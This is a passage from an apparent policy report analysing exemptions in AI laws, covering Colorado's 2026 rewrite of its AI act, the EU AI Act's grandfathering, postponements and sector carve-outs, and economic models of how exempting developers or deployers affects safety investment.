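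In effect, the legislature extended most of the small-deployer exemption to large companies and dropped its conditions. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the removed provisions as important safety and testing requirements. Small firms gained less than large ones from the rewrite because they were already going to be exempt from the most expensive paperwork, and like everyone else they must now keep compliance records for three years.

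The wording on human review may restore some relief for small firms. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the tool, and must not simply accept its output. But the Colorado General Assembly requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm of six people could argue that it cannot spare or train a reviewer, but a national bank could hardly make that argument.

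Under the old act, developers had to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable limitations in their documentation and describe how they had evaluated the system. They now have to disclose only known limitations and risks, and don't have to describe any evaluation. A developer that never tests its tool for discrimination knows of fewer problems and so has less to disclose.

The test for whether a company that modifies a tool becomes its developer also changed, from whether the modification creates new risks to whether it gives the tool a new use. An employer that retrains a purchased hiring tool on its own records does not change what the tool is for, so it doesn't become a developer, even if the retraining makes the tool discriminate. The vendor's documentation then describes a version the employer no longer runs, and nobody has to write new documentation. In the EU, the same employer might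 become the provider and have to reassess the tool.

The act's ban on contract terms that shift liability for discrimination resembles the clause in SB 1047, but it has a large exception. If the developer has supplied its documentation and a deployer uses the tool in a way the developer did not intend, document or market, the developer is not liable and can enforce a contract that makes the deployer cover the developer's losses. A developer can therefore avoid much of its potential liability by defining the intended use narrowly, for instance by writing that recruiters must not rely on a score to reject anyone.

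Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that the ban on shifting liability may lead both sides to test their systems after all, because each will want to prove that it took reasonable care. That is plausible for a large employer that expects lawsuits. A small landlord has less incentive to test, and a rejected tenant who sees no assessment of the tool will often lack the evidence to sue.

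### Getting documents down the chain

How much of this works in practice will depend on the attorney general's rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would create a "midstream developer" category for companies that build another developer's decision tool into their own products. These companies would have to make reasonable efforts to collect the upstream developer's documentation and pass it to their customers.

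The draft's example is a firm that builds an application on another company's large language model. This example is awkward because the company that made a general model may not count as a developer under the act and may not have written any documentation for the firm to collect. The draft also refers to documentation under section 1704 of the act, but that section contains the deployer's notices, and the developer's documentation is in section 1702.

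A developer could withhold information only if it was a trade secret or another law protected it. The developer would have to identify the legal basis and supply enough other information to meet the act's requirements.

The draft rules are stricter for deployers than the act may suggest. The act excuses an employer from disclosing certain details it never received from the developer. But according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer that can't explain the main reasons for an adverse result would break the proposed rules, so it could not use a tool whose vendor was unable to supply those reasons. If that requirement survives, the employer will bear the legal risk when its vendor doesn't provide them, and vendors that want to sell in Colorado will have to build tools whose individual results can be explained.

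Who counts as the deployer is also unsettled when a contractor runs the tool. For example, a staffing agency may rank the applicants while the employer chooses from the top of the list. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the attorney general asked for comments on which of them should have the deployer's duties, and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes a similar request about vendors that operate a tool on a customer's behalf. If each can claim that the other is the deployer, the applicant may get no explanation.

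Companies have little time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that an October revision kept the start date of 1 January 2027. The department promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months, a grace period or staged dates. It fairly complains that a statement of enforcement policy does not bind anyone. This matters most to small deployers, who must wait for their vendors' documents before writing their own notices.

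### Context and control

One argument for putting duties on deployers is that a developer can't see the conditions in which its model is used. When an employer uses a tool to rank job applicants, the results depend on who applies, what score the employer considers too low and whether recruiters read past the first ten names. A tool that treats men and women alike across the country may not do so among the applicants for one warehouse. A developer responsible for every use would also have good reason to refuse risky customers, including some with a legitimate need.

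The opposing argument is that the developer is better able to find and fix a fault. Suppose 500 employers use the same tool, and it marks down people with gaps in their work history, who are more often women. The developer has the training data and can look for the pattern across all its tests. An employer that hires six people a year has too few results to notice it. If only deployers have a duty to check, 500 firms must each look for the same fault and most will miss it, whereas the developer could correct it once and send everyone the update. Economists have also modelled a related danger, that rules binding only the downstream firm can leave the product less safe.

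That works for a hosted tool, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

For catastrophic risks, the argument for placing duties on the developer is much stronger. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon depends very little on which hospital or bank has licensed it, and neither could run the tests for that ability. SB 53 is therefore right to place no duties on deployers. Its failure to cover modifiers is harder to defend, because a modifier may remove the safeguards that the developer tested.

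Discrimination depends on both the tool and its setting, so neither the developer nor the deployer can assess it alone. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to reflecting this, since it required the developer to explain how it had tested the system and the deployer to report what happened when real people applied. Its exemption for small deployers would have been easier to defend if it had applied only where the developer had already completed an impact assessment. A letting agency with 30 staff could then have skipped its own assessment because the developer, which was better equipped, had done one.

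## Existing systems and already regulated industries

Some exemptions apply to products that were on sale before the AI law, or to products whose makers already answered to another regulator. These exemptions tend to benefit established firms, whether or not the legislature meant to favour them.

### Products already on the market

In law, grandfathering means exempting existing products from a new rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the EU AI Act indefinitely grandfathers only high-risk systems not intended for public authorities. Other older products get more time to comply.

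| Product | On the market or in use before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private use | The start of the high-risk rules | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The start of the high-risk rules | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large border, migration and security databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
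| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright prohibitions apply to a system of any age.

The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

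The delay also enlarged the exempt group. Article 111 used to protect high-risk systems sold before 2 August 2026, but its cut-off is now the date the rules start to apply. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply under the old text, but now never has to unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. The cut-off moved by sixteen months for recruitment and credit tools and by two years for AI in regulated products.

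### Two hiring tools

Suppose two vendors independently build hiring tools that work the same way and make the same mistakes. Vendor A makes its first EU sale to a private employer in November 2027, and Vendor B makes its first in February 2028.

Vendor B has to meet all the high-risk requirements before its first sale, including examining its data for bias, while Vendor A has none of these duties. The exemption in Article 111 covers deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses A's tool is exempt from the deployer's duties too. Nobody else takes on these duties. Rejected applicants can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

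The exemption covers a type and model of system. According to the amending regulation's preamble, one lawful sale before the date exempts every later copy with the same design. Vendor A could therefore sell its tool to a new employer in 2032 without ever complying with the high-risk rules.

| What happens to A's tool after 2 December 2027 | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A sells unchanged copies to new customers | Still exempt |
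| A translates the menus or fixes a security flaw without affecting the rankings | Still exempt |
| A retrains the tool, and its error rates for men and women shift | Probably loses the exemption |
| A adds a feature that scores video interviews | Almost certainly loses the exemption |

The Act's original preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, the test for when a customer becomes a provider. That test suits older tools badly because their vendors, like Vendor A, never had to make an assessment. Vendor B can plan for retraining in its assessment and stay within the limits it sets there, but Vendor A has no such limits to rely on.

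This gives A a reason to leave faults unfixed. If it discovers in 2029 that its tool gives lower scores to people returning from parental leave, retraining it would help those applicants but could bring the tool under the full rules and their compliance costs. Still, few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long, so many of these exemptions may not last.

### Missing standards and legal certainty

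The delay happened mainly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that its system complies. Without such a standard, the provider has to guess what level of accuracy or what kind of bias test will satisfy a regulator.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Governments were also late in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking systems. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of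 the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that there were practical difficulties but warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. One postponed duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission's template for it is still a draft and that the duty applies from December 2027. If a welfare office has a tool for deciding claims by that date, claimants may wait until August 2030 for the Act's protections.

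PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* cites an initial Commission estimate that the simplification measures could save €297 million to €433 million. The estimate covers a broad set of measures and does not separate out the savings from the delay.

Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the rules, but they don't justify an exemption with no end date. Once the standards exist, Vendor A can follow them as easily as Vendor B. The better argument for grandfathering is legal certainty, because companies designed products and signed contracts under the earlier law, and rebuilding a finished system can cost more than building it to comply from the start. That argument is persuasive for a tool that went on sale in 2022, but much weaker for one that goes on sale in November 2027, more than three years after the EU adopted the Act. The EU could have set a final deadline for private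 systems, as it did for public ones.

The new dates are also fixed. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, the rules will apply anyway and companies will have to comply without standards, which is the problem the delay was meant to solve.

### Machinery and other regulated products

An industrial robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close already has to comply with EU machinery law. The 2026 amendment took such machines out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the change is meant to remove overlapping requirements while keeping an equivalent level of safety.

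For manufacturers, the replacement should cover nearly the same risk. The new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. But the regulation's list leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, so a factory's duties to supervise the robot and watch for problems will have to come from ordinary workplace safety law. If the Commission is late, neither law will impose specific high-risk AI requirements on manufacturers for a period, though the general machinery rules will still apply.

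The EU gave machinery makers relief before the replacement rules existed. It was more careful with medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, which EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* names as sectors where rules may overlap. In these sectors, the Commission can limit an AI Act duty only if the sector's law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties qualify. A maker of medical devices therefore keeps its AI Act duties until the Commission has identified equivalents in the sector's law.

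The EU has not given banks a similar exemption for credit scoring. DLA Piper (2026) points out that lenders already face strict rules on the models they use and now also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. Some of the work is bound to overlap, but the rules protect against different harms. Capital rules are meant to keep a bank solvent when borrowers default, and a scoring model could serve that aim while turning away many reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood.

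### Hospitals, banks and insurers in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act treated a bank as compliant if it was subject to examination under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the act. Those rules also had to require the bank to audit its systems for unlawful discrimination and correct any it found. An insurer was treated as compliant if it was subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms and consumer data, which forbids unfair discrimination. Both provisions replaced the act's duties with other rules aimed at the same risk, discrimination, although the insurance law did not have to match each of those duties.

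The 2026 act still covers decisions about lending and insurance, including prices and claims. Any relief it gives a bank or insurer matters less than before, because the act requires less of everyone.

Health care gained much more from the rewrite. Ropes & Gray explains that the 2024 act exempted organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, only in limited circumstances. The 2026 act relieves them and their contractors, known as business associates, of many developer and deployer duties. A hospital must still give patients a general notice about its use of "advanced technologies". Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that the act does not define this term. The hospital must also explain how it uses AI to decide who gets financial assistance, and it has the usual duties when it uses AI to hire staff.

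HIPAA is a poor substitute for most of what the exemption removes. It protects the privacy and security of medical records and lets patients ask for corrections to them. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to choose which patients join a programme for people with chronic illness, and the tool underestimates how ill poorer patients are. The hospital can comply fully with HIPAA without noticing the error. A patient left out of the programme gets the general notice but has no right under the act to an explanation or a human review.

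Both Colorado acts also exempt medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Relying on FDA oversight instead is easier to defend, since the agency is concerned with whether a device is safe and works. That oversight is meant to protect patients from harms such as a wrong diagnosis, but it offers less protection to someone whom a hospital unfairly refuses treatment.

### Providers that classify their own systems

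Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk, even though it is meant for a listed use, if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review;
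- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants cannot use the exception. A tool that only puts CVs into a common layout can probably use it, and Freshfields gives the similar example of turning unstructured material into structured data.

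Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion that its system is not high-risk before the system goes on sale. If the provider is right, neither it nor its customers have any high-risk duties for the system. The provider must still write down its assessment, register the system in an EU database and give regulators the assessment if they ask.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit how far providers can use this exception. Requiring a human to look at the result would not be enough to qualify. If a provider split a hiring product into one module that extracts skills and another that compares them, regulators would assess the modules together. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. The Act required final guidelines by February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting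 on a draft in May.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for systems that providers had classified as exempt. The two data protection bodies objected in a joint opinion, and warned in their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) of "an undesirable incentive for providers to unduly claim exemptions". They also considered the savings marginal, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council restored the requirement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

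The surviving duty is weaker than the original. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to enter a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or a list of the countries where it is available. An employer checking the database can therefore see that a vendor relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why the vendor thinks it applies. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning, and the entry at least lets them know there is reasoning to ask for.

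### Military and government work

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the wording published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, this exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same facial recognition system to an army and a city's police force cannot claim the exclusion for the system it sells to the police.

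The AI Act excludes military systems because national security is the responsibility of member states rather than the EU. The exclusion does not depend on a finding that these systems are safe or that another law covers the same risks. Each government decides what testing to require, and the AI Act does not oblige anyone to fill gaps in those requirements.

SB 1047 had a much smaller exception for federal work. The bill would not have applied to the extent that it conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a classified contract had barred outsiders from examining a model, the developer could probably have skipped the annual audit of that model. It would still have had to test the model and protect it from theft. The agency could have asked for its own audit, but the bill could not have required the agency to do so.

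### Old products and established companies

Among these provisions, only grandfathering depends on when a product went on sale, and it protects existing products rather than existing companies. A two-person start-up that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 gets the exemption, while a large software company that launches a new one in 2028 does not. In practice, established firms still gain more because they have more products on sale. A newcomer in 2028 has to recover compliance costs that some of its competitors never paid.

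New firms can use the other rules, though these often suit existing firms. A new robot maker gets the same treatment under machinery law as an old one. A start-up that handles patient data for a Colorado hospital as its business associate can share the hospital's exemption. The 2026 EU amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people or property. Manufacturers with large product ranges benefit most, but the distinction is reasonable for a firm of any age.

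The argument for exempting industries to avoid duplicate audits depends on whether both audits would examine the same thing. It is fairly strong for machinery and medical devices but weak for hospitals that are exempt because they follow a privacy law.

Grandfathering also gives regulators less information than self-classification does. A vendor that considers its CV formatter harmless must still register it in the EU database. Vendor A's applicant-ranking tool is plainly high-risk, but Vendor A does not have to register it because the exemption also covers registration. An applicant rejected by the tool in 2030 will have no easy way to learn that it is exempt, or that they would have had more protection if Vendor B's tool had rejected them.

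## What economic models predict when one party is exempt

If a law requires a hiring tool to meet a safety standard but exempts the laboratory that built the underlying model, the laboratory may leave more of the safety work to its customers. Economists use game theory to study such responses. They specify what each party can choose and what it earns, then work out what each party would do if it cared only about profit.

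Few models of the AI supply chain deal with safety duties. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026), for example, studies competition policy and computing subsidies. Two models from 2025 are more relevant to exemptions. One covers the case where only the downstream company has to meet a safety standard, and the other covers how a legal definition of openness affects what developers release.

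### A weak standard for specialists alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a field such as medicine. They treat safety as a single number, and the parties move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
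2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the general model to safety level a.
4. The specialist raises the finished product to level b, or leaves it at a.

If either party drops out, both earn nothing. The penalties for missing a minimum are so severe that nobody risks them.

In the simplest version of the game, the payoffs are:

- developer: s × r × b − c × a²
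- specialist: (1 − s) × r × b − d × (b − a)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, s is the developer's share of that revenue, and c and d set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each additional unit of safety costs a party more than the last.

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost more than it earns. It adds (1 − s)r/2d in total, regardless of the developer's own investment, a. If the developer invests less, the specialist doesn't make up the difference, so final safety falls and the developer loses revenue. The developer therefore does best by investing sr/2c.

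Suppose the parties split the revenue equally and r, c and d all equal 1. Each party then adds 0.25 to safety, final safety is 0.50, and each party earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.40 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lets the developer stop investing in safety, because the specialist must then reach 0.40 alone. Doing so costs the specialist 0.16 and earns it 0.20, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The developer also earns 0.20 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

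The rule lets the developer count on the specialist to compensate for its cuts, up to the legal minimum. With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety to that minimum, and a minimum above 0.50 raises final safety. The harmful range shrinks when the developer receives a smaller share of the revenue. With a 20% share, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.50.

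These figures are an illustration based on the paper's equations. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the minimum is 0.49 and the unregulated level is 0.50, so the loss of safety is tiny. The parties also renegotiate their shares, and the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, as long as both parties receive part of the revenue, there is always a minimum just below the unregulated level that backfires, but they do not prove that the loss is large.

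In a fuller version of the model, both parties also invest in performance. In one example with three specialists in different fields, a safety minimum of 1.2 that applies only to the specialists makes the product less safe in two of the fields and lowers total safety across all three. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 variants of the fuller game with a single specialist, and found cases of backfiring under each of three bargaining rules.

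### Adding a duty for the developer

The table continues the illustration, with equal shares and r, c and d each equal to 1. The first and last rows match examples in the paper.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
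| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.110 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Regulating both parties avoids the backfiring effect only if the developer's minimum is high enough. At 0.10, the developer still does better by cutting its safety work to the minimum and leaving the rest to the specialist. Above about 0.11, which is less than half of what the developer would have done without any rules, it no longer benefits from cutting back, and final safety returns to 0.50. A modest requirement on the developer can therefore be enough to make up for a weak one on the specialist.

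A strict standard for the specialist alone doesn't lower safety. When the minimum is 1.00, the product is as safe as when the law regulates both parties. But the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit. Exempting the developer can therefore hurt the smaller company without hurting the public.

The last row shows that, with suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more, but neither can credibly promise to do so, because it could save money by breaking the promise. The law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that this always works when the developer's minimum is set slightly above its unregulated level and the specialist's minimum rises by twice as much. They suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask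 for regulation.

Exempting the specialist instead has no comparable danger in the simple game. With a fixed revenue share, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever level of safety the developer provides, so a minimum of 0.40 for the developer alone would raise final safety to 0.65. The main risk is that a very high minimum would make the developer abandon the product.

### A model that reaches the opposite conclusion

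*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. In its model, one developer sells several competing firms access to its AI. The firms could be travel agencies that run chatbots. Accidents cost the agencies money, for instance when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the developer and the agencies can prevent accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The developer invests first, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access, and the agencies invest last.

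Each agency has a target for total safety training and makes up any shortfall left by the developer. Suppose the target is 100 units of useful data and the developer supplies 60, so an agency adds 40. A legal minimum of 80 has no effect because the total is already 100. If the minimum is 120, the developer still supplies 60 and the agency adds 60. Tsoy proves that a minimum for the downstream firms never reduces the developer's investment, though a very strict one may lead firms not to use the model.

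Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and to their model's lack of downstream competition and direct bargaining. The last point is a little unfair, since their model does include bargaining, though it takes place before anyone has invested. The cost assumption seems to matter most. In Tsoy's model, each additional unit of data costs an agency the same amount, so agencies fully replace missing upstream work even without regulation, and a weak minimum gives the developer no new opportunity to pass work on. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist's costs rise steeply, so it replaces missing work only when the law requires it.

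Neither assumption fits every kind of safety work. A travel agency can probably write another thousand examples of good answers about refunds for about the same price as the first, as Tsoy assumes. A company that builds a hiring tool may find it much harder to correct a bias that it cannot trace to its source in someone else's model. Rising costs and backfiring are both more plausible in that case.

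Tsoy's model doesn't support exempting developers either. The developer's safety work benefits every customer, but bargaining gives the developer only part of that benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. When the downstream firms also invest, a moderate safety minimum for the developer raises the industry's total profit. The two papers differ on the damage a weak downstream rule can do, but in both a moderate upstream duty can help.

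### Thresholds for openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines exemptions for open models. In the paper, a developer already has a model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, every component is public and anyone can use the model for any purpose. Close to 0, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and charges for access. A specialist then improves the model, at a lower cost if it is more open.

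The regulator chooses a threshold t and a penalty p. A model counts as open if its openness, w, is at least t. Otherwise the developer pays p, which represents the cost of the duties that open models escape. The developer's payoff is:

[e × w + s × (1 − w)] × Q − q × w − h × Q × (1 − w) − p, where p is due only if w is below t.

Here q is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and Q is its performance afterwards. The term s is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, e is the value of the good reputation it gains from openness, and h is the cost of hosting. A more open developer gives up fees and pays more to document and release the model, but it gains reputation and saves on hosting.

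Qiu and colleagues derive a cutoff for the penalty:

p* = t × [(s − e − h) × Q + q]

If the penalty is below a cutoff, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. If the penalty is above the cutoff, the developer opens the model only as far as the threshold requires. Doubling the threshold doubles the cutoff if nothing else changes. The cutoff is also higher for a developer with a stronger model, because it has more revenue to lose.

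The effects of a rule depend on the model's initial performance. If the model is weak, opening it can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves it so much. In one example, a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 have these effects:

| Outcome | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Performance after the specialist's work | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
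| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

If the model is already strong, a rule that persuades the developer to open it transfers money from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer stays closed and both companies lose without any gain in openness. If the threshold and the penalty are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model.

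The cutoff formula is less reliable than these results. It treats final performance as the same whether or not the developer opens the model, although the specialist can do much more with an open one. With the example's numbers, the formula gives a cutoff above 0.10, but a penalty of 0.05 is enough. A regulator who used the formula could set the penalty more than twice as high as necessary.

The EU's equivalent of the penalty is the cost of the documentation and other duties that the AI Act waives for qualifying open models. For the developer of a leading closed model, this saving is probably far too small to make up for lost fees, so the exemption is unlikely to persuade it to publish the weights. A systemic-risk model would not qualify for the exemption. Qiu and colleagues also treat openness as a single scale, while the EU applies several separate tests.

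The model is of limited use for judging whether the exemption is wise. Qiu and colleagues count openness and performance as benefits but leave out safety, so making a dangerous model more open and more capable would count as an improvement. They acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. The model also omits the value of the documentation that a downstream company loses when the publisher is exempt.

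*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rival developer that arrives in a second period. The first developer may initially charge a low fee so that its customer gains experience with the model and stays. If the law requires full openness, the rival's model becomes easier to adopt and the customer will leave anyway, so the first developer charges a high fee in the first period. The customer then invests less in adapting the model at first, and total welfare can fall.

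Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap", but it occurs only in a narrow range of their main numerical example. There, their measure of how much customers learn from using one model runs from 0 to about 0.27, and by their equations the requirement lowers welfare only above about 0.26. The trap can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to the rival's model. The paper leaves out the safety benefits of disclosure. Its result is an argument against forcing developers to be open and applies less directly to an exemption they can decline.

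### Competition, liability and evasion

The backfiring result depends on the specialist having no alternative to the developer. In the illustration, the specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04 when the developer stops investing, but it stays because leaving would earn it nothing. If another developer offered a safer model on the original terms, the specialist would switch, so the first developer would have a reason to keep investing. Competition has this effect only if customers can tell which model is safer. An exemption from supplying documentation could therefore weaken the competition that might otherwise prevent backfiring.

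In Tsoy's model, additional developers reduce fees but don't change safety investment. Open-weight models give customers another option, but a firm that chooses one generally ends up with less safety training in total, because no provider is paying for further work on behalf of all its customers.

Neither 2025 model includes liability for harm. Adding it to the illustration changes the result, but a safety minimum for the specialist can still lower final safety. Suppose the developer must pay damages of 0.25 for every unit by which final safety falls short of 1. With no safety minimum, it now invests 0.375 and final safety is 0.625. A minimum of 0.40 for the specialist no longer has any effect, because the damages make it too expensive for the developer to stop investing. But at a minimum of 0.45, the developer does stop, and final safety falls to 0.45.

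*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents to AI supply chains: if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to prevent it. Tsoy reaches a different result in a model extension where the developer and its customers negotiate safety work and fees together. Shifting liability between them then changes only the fees, because the developer passes its share on to the customers. A bank might be able to negotiate such a contract, but a letting agency that accepts a vendor's standard terms cannot, so the principle from accident economics is the better guide for small customers.

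The customer who deploys an AI system may not bear the full loss either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds that deployers check AI systems too little whenever they pay for only part of the harm the systems cause. Each deployer also bears the whole cost of its checks, while others benefit from the resulting tools and knowledge. If a law exempts the developer and relies on deployers to find faults, both problems reduce checking.

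These models also leave out evasion. Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties deter every violation, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer can pay the penalty but cannot exaggerate its openness. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates companies that learn to game legal rules in general.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* examines what happens when ambiguous rules become precise enough for companies to calculate where they stand. The change raised the measure of conduct near the legal limit from 0.367 to 0.411 and average consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Precise thresholds make it easier for honest companies to comply, but other companies can use them to work out how far they can go.

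### Which exemptions the models bear on

The backfiring model best fits a law that sets a safety standard for a finished product but none for the AI model inside it. The EU's high-risk rules come close. A hiring tool will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, but the developer of the underlying AI model has no safety minimum unless the model poses systemic risk. Whether the rules could backfire depends partly on how demanding the requirements turn out to be. If they are weaker than what employers already insist on, the developer may be able to cut back on safety.

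SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on developers and none on their customers, so the backfiring argument does not apply to them. It doesn't apply to their exemptions for smaller developers either, because the acts don't make a small developer's customers do safety work in its place. The exemptions leave safety at whatever level the market and other laws produce.

Colorado's 2024 act put duties of care on both parties, as Laufer and colleagues would recommend. The 2026 replacement does not guarantee the developer a minimum level of safety in the finished product, so the model largely doesn't apply to that act.

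This difficulty applies to the theory as a whole. In the models, a regulator sets a level of safety and companies reach it. Most of the laws instead require companies to assess risks, publish plans or report accidents, which they can do without making their products safer. A developer that cut its own safety work therefore could not assume that a customer's impact assessment would make up for it.

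The models also apply better to ordinary faults than to catastrophes. A rule can backfire only if the developer would invest in safety without any law, which in this model means that customers pay for it. Employers may well pay more for an accurate hiring tool. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a model's use in a biological attack, since most of the victims would be strangers to them. If the market supplies little of that protection, a weak rule can't reduce it much. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

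None of these models includes a revenue or headcount threshold, so they cannot predict whether a company would stay small or split itself up to keep an exemption. Their safety levels also have no real units. To tell whether an actual standard falls in the harmful range, a regulator would need to know what safety work costs each company, how well one company's work can replace another's, and how much more customers pay for a safer product. Laufer and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities, so their model shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is.

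## What companies have done under the exemptions

Exempt companies usually file nothing, so researchers have had to compare what companies choose to publish with what the law requires. They have done this for people who share models online, employers in New York City and frontier developers in California.

### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public models, datasets and small applications on Hugging Face for references to the EU AI Act. They included everything created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They collected about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages on which owners describe their work), a million discussion threads and more than 70 million notes that developers wrote when changing a file.

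The search found 2,000 cards that seemed to mention the Act. Two coders classified each one separately, agreed on 95% of them, and settled the rest together. They excluded about 600, partly because "AIA" is also the language code for Arosi. That left 1,394 cards in English that referred to the Act, or about one in 3,000.

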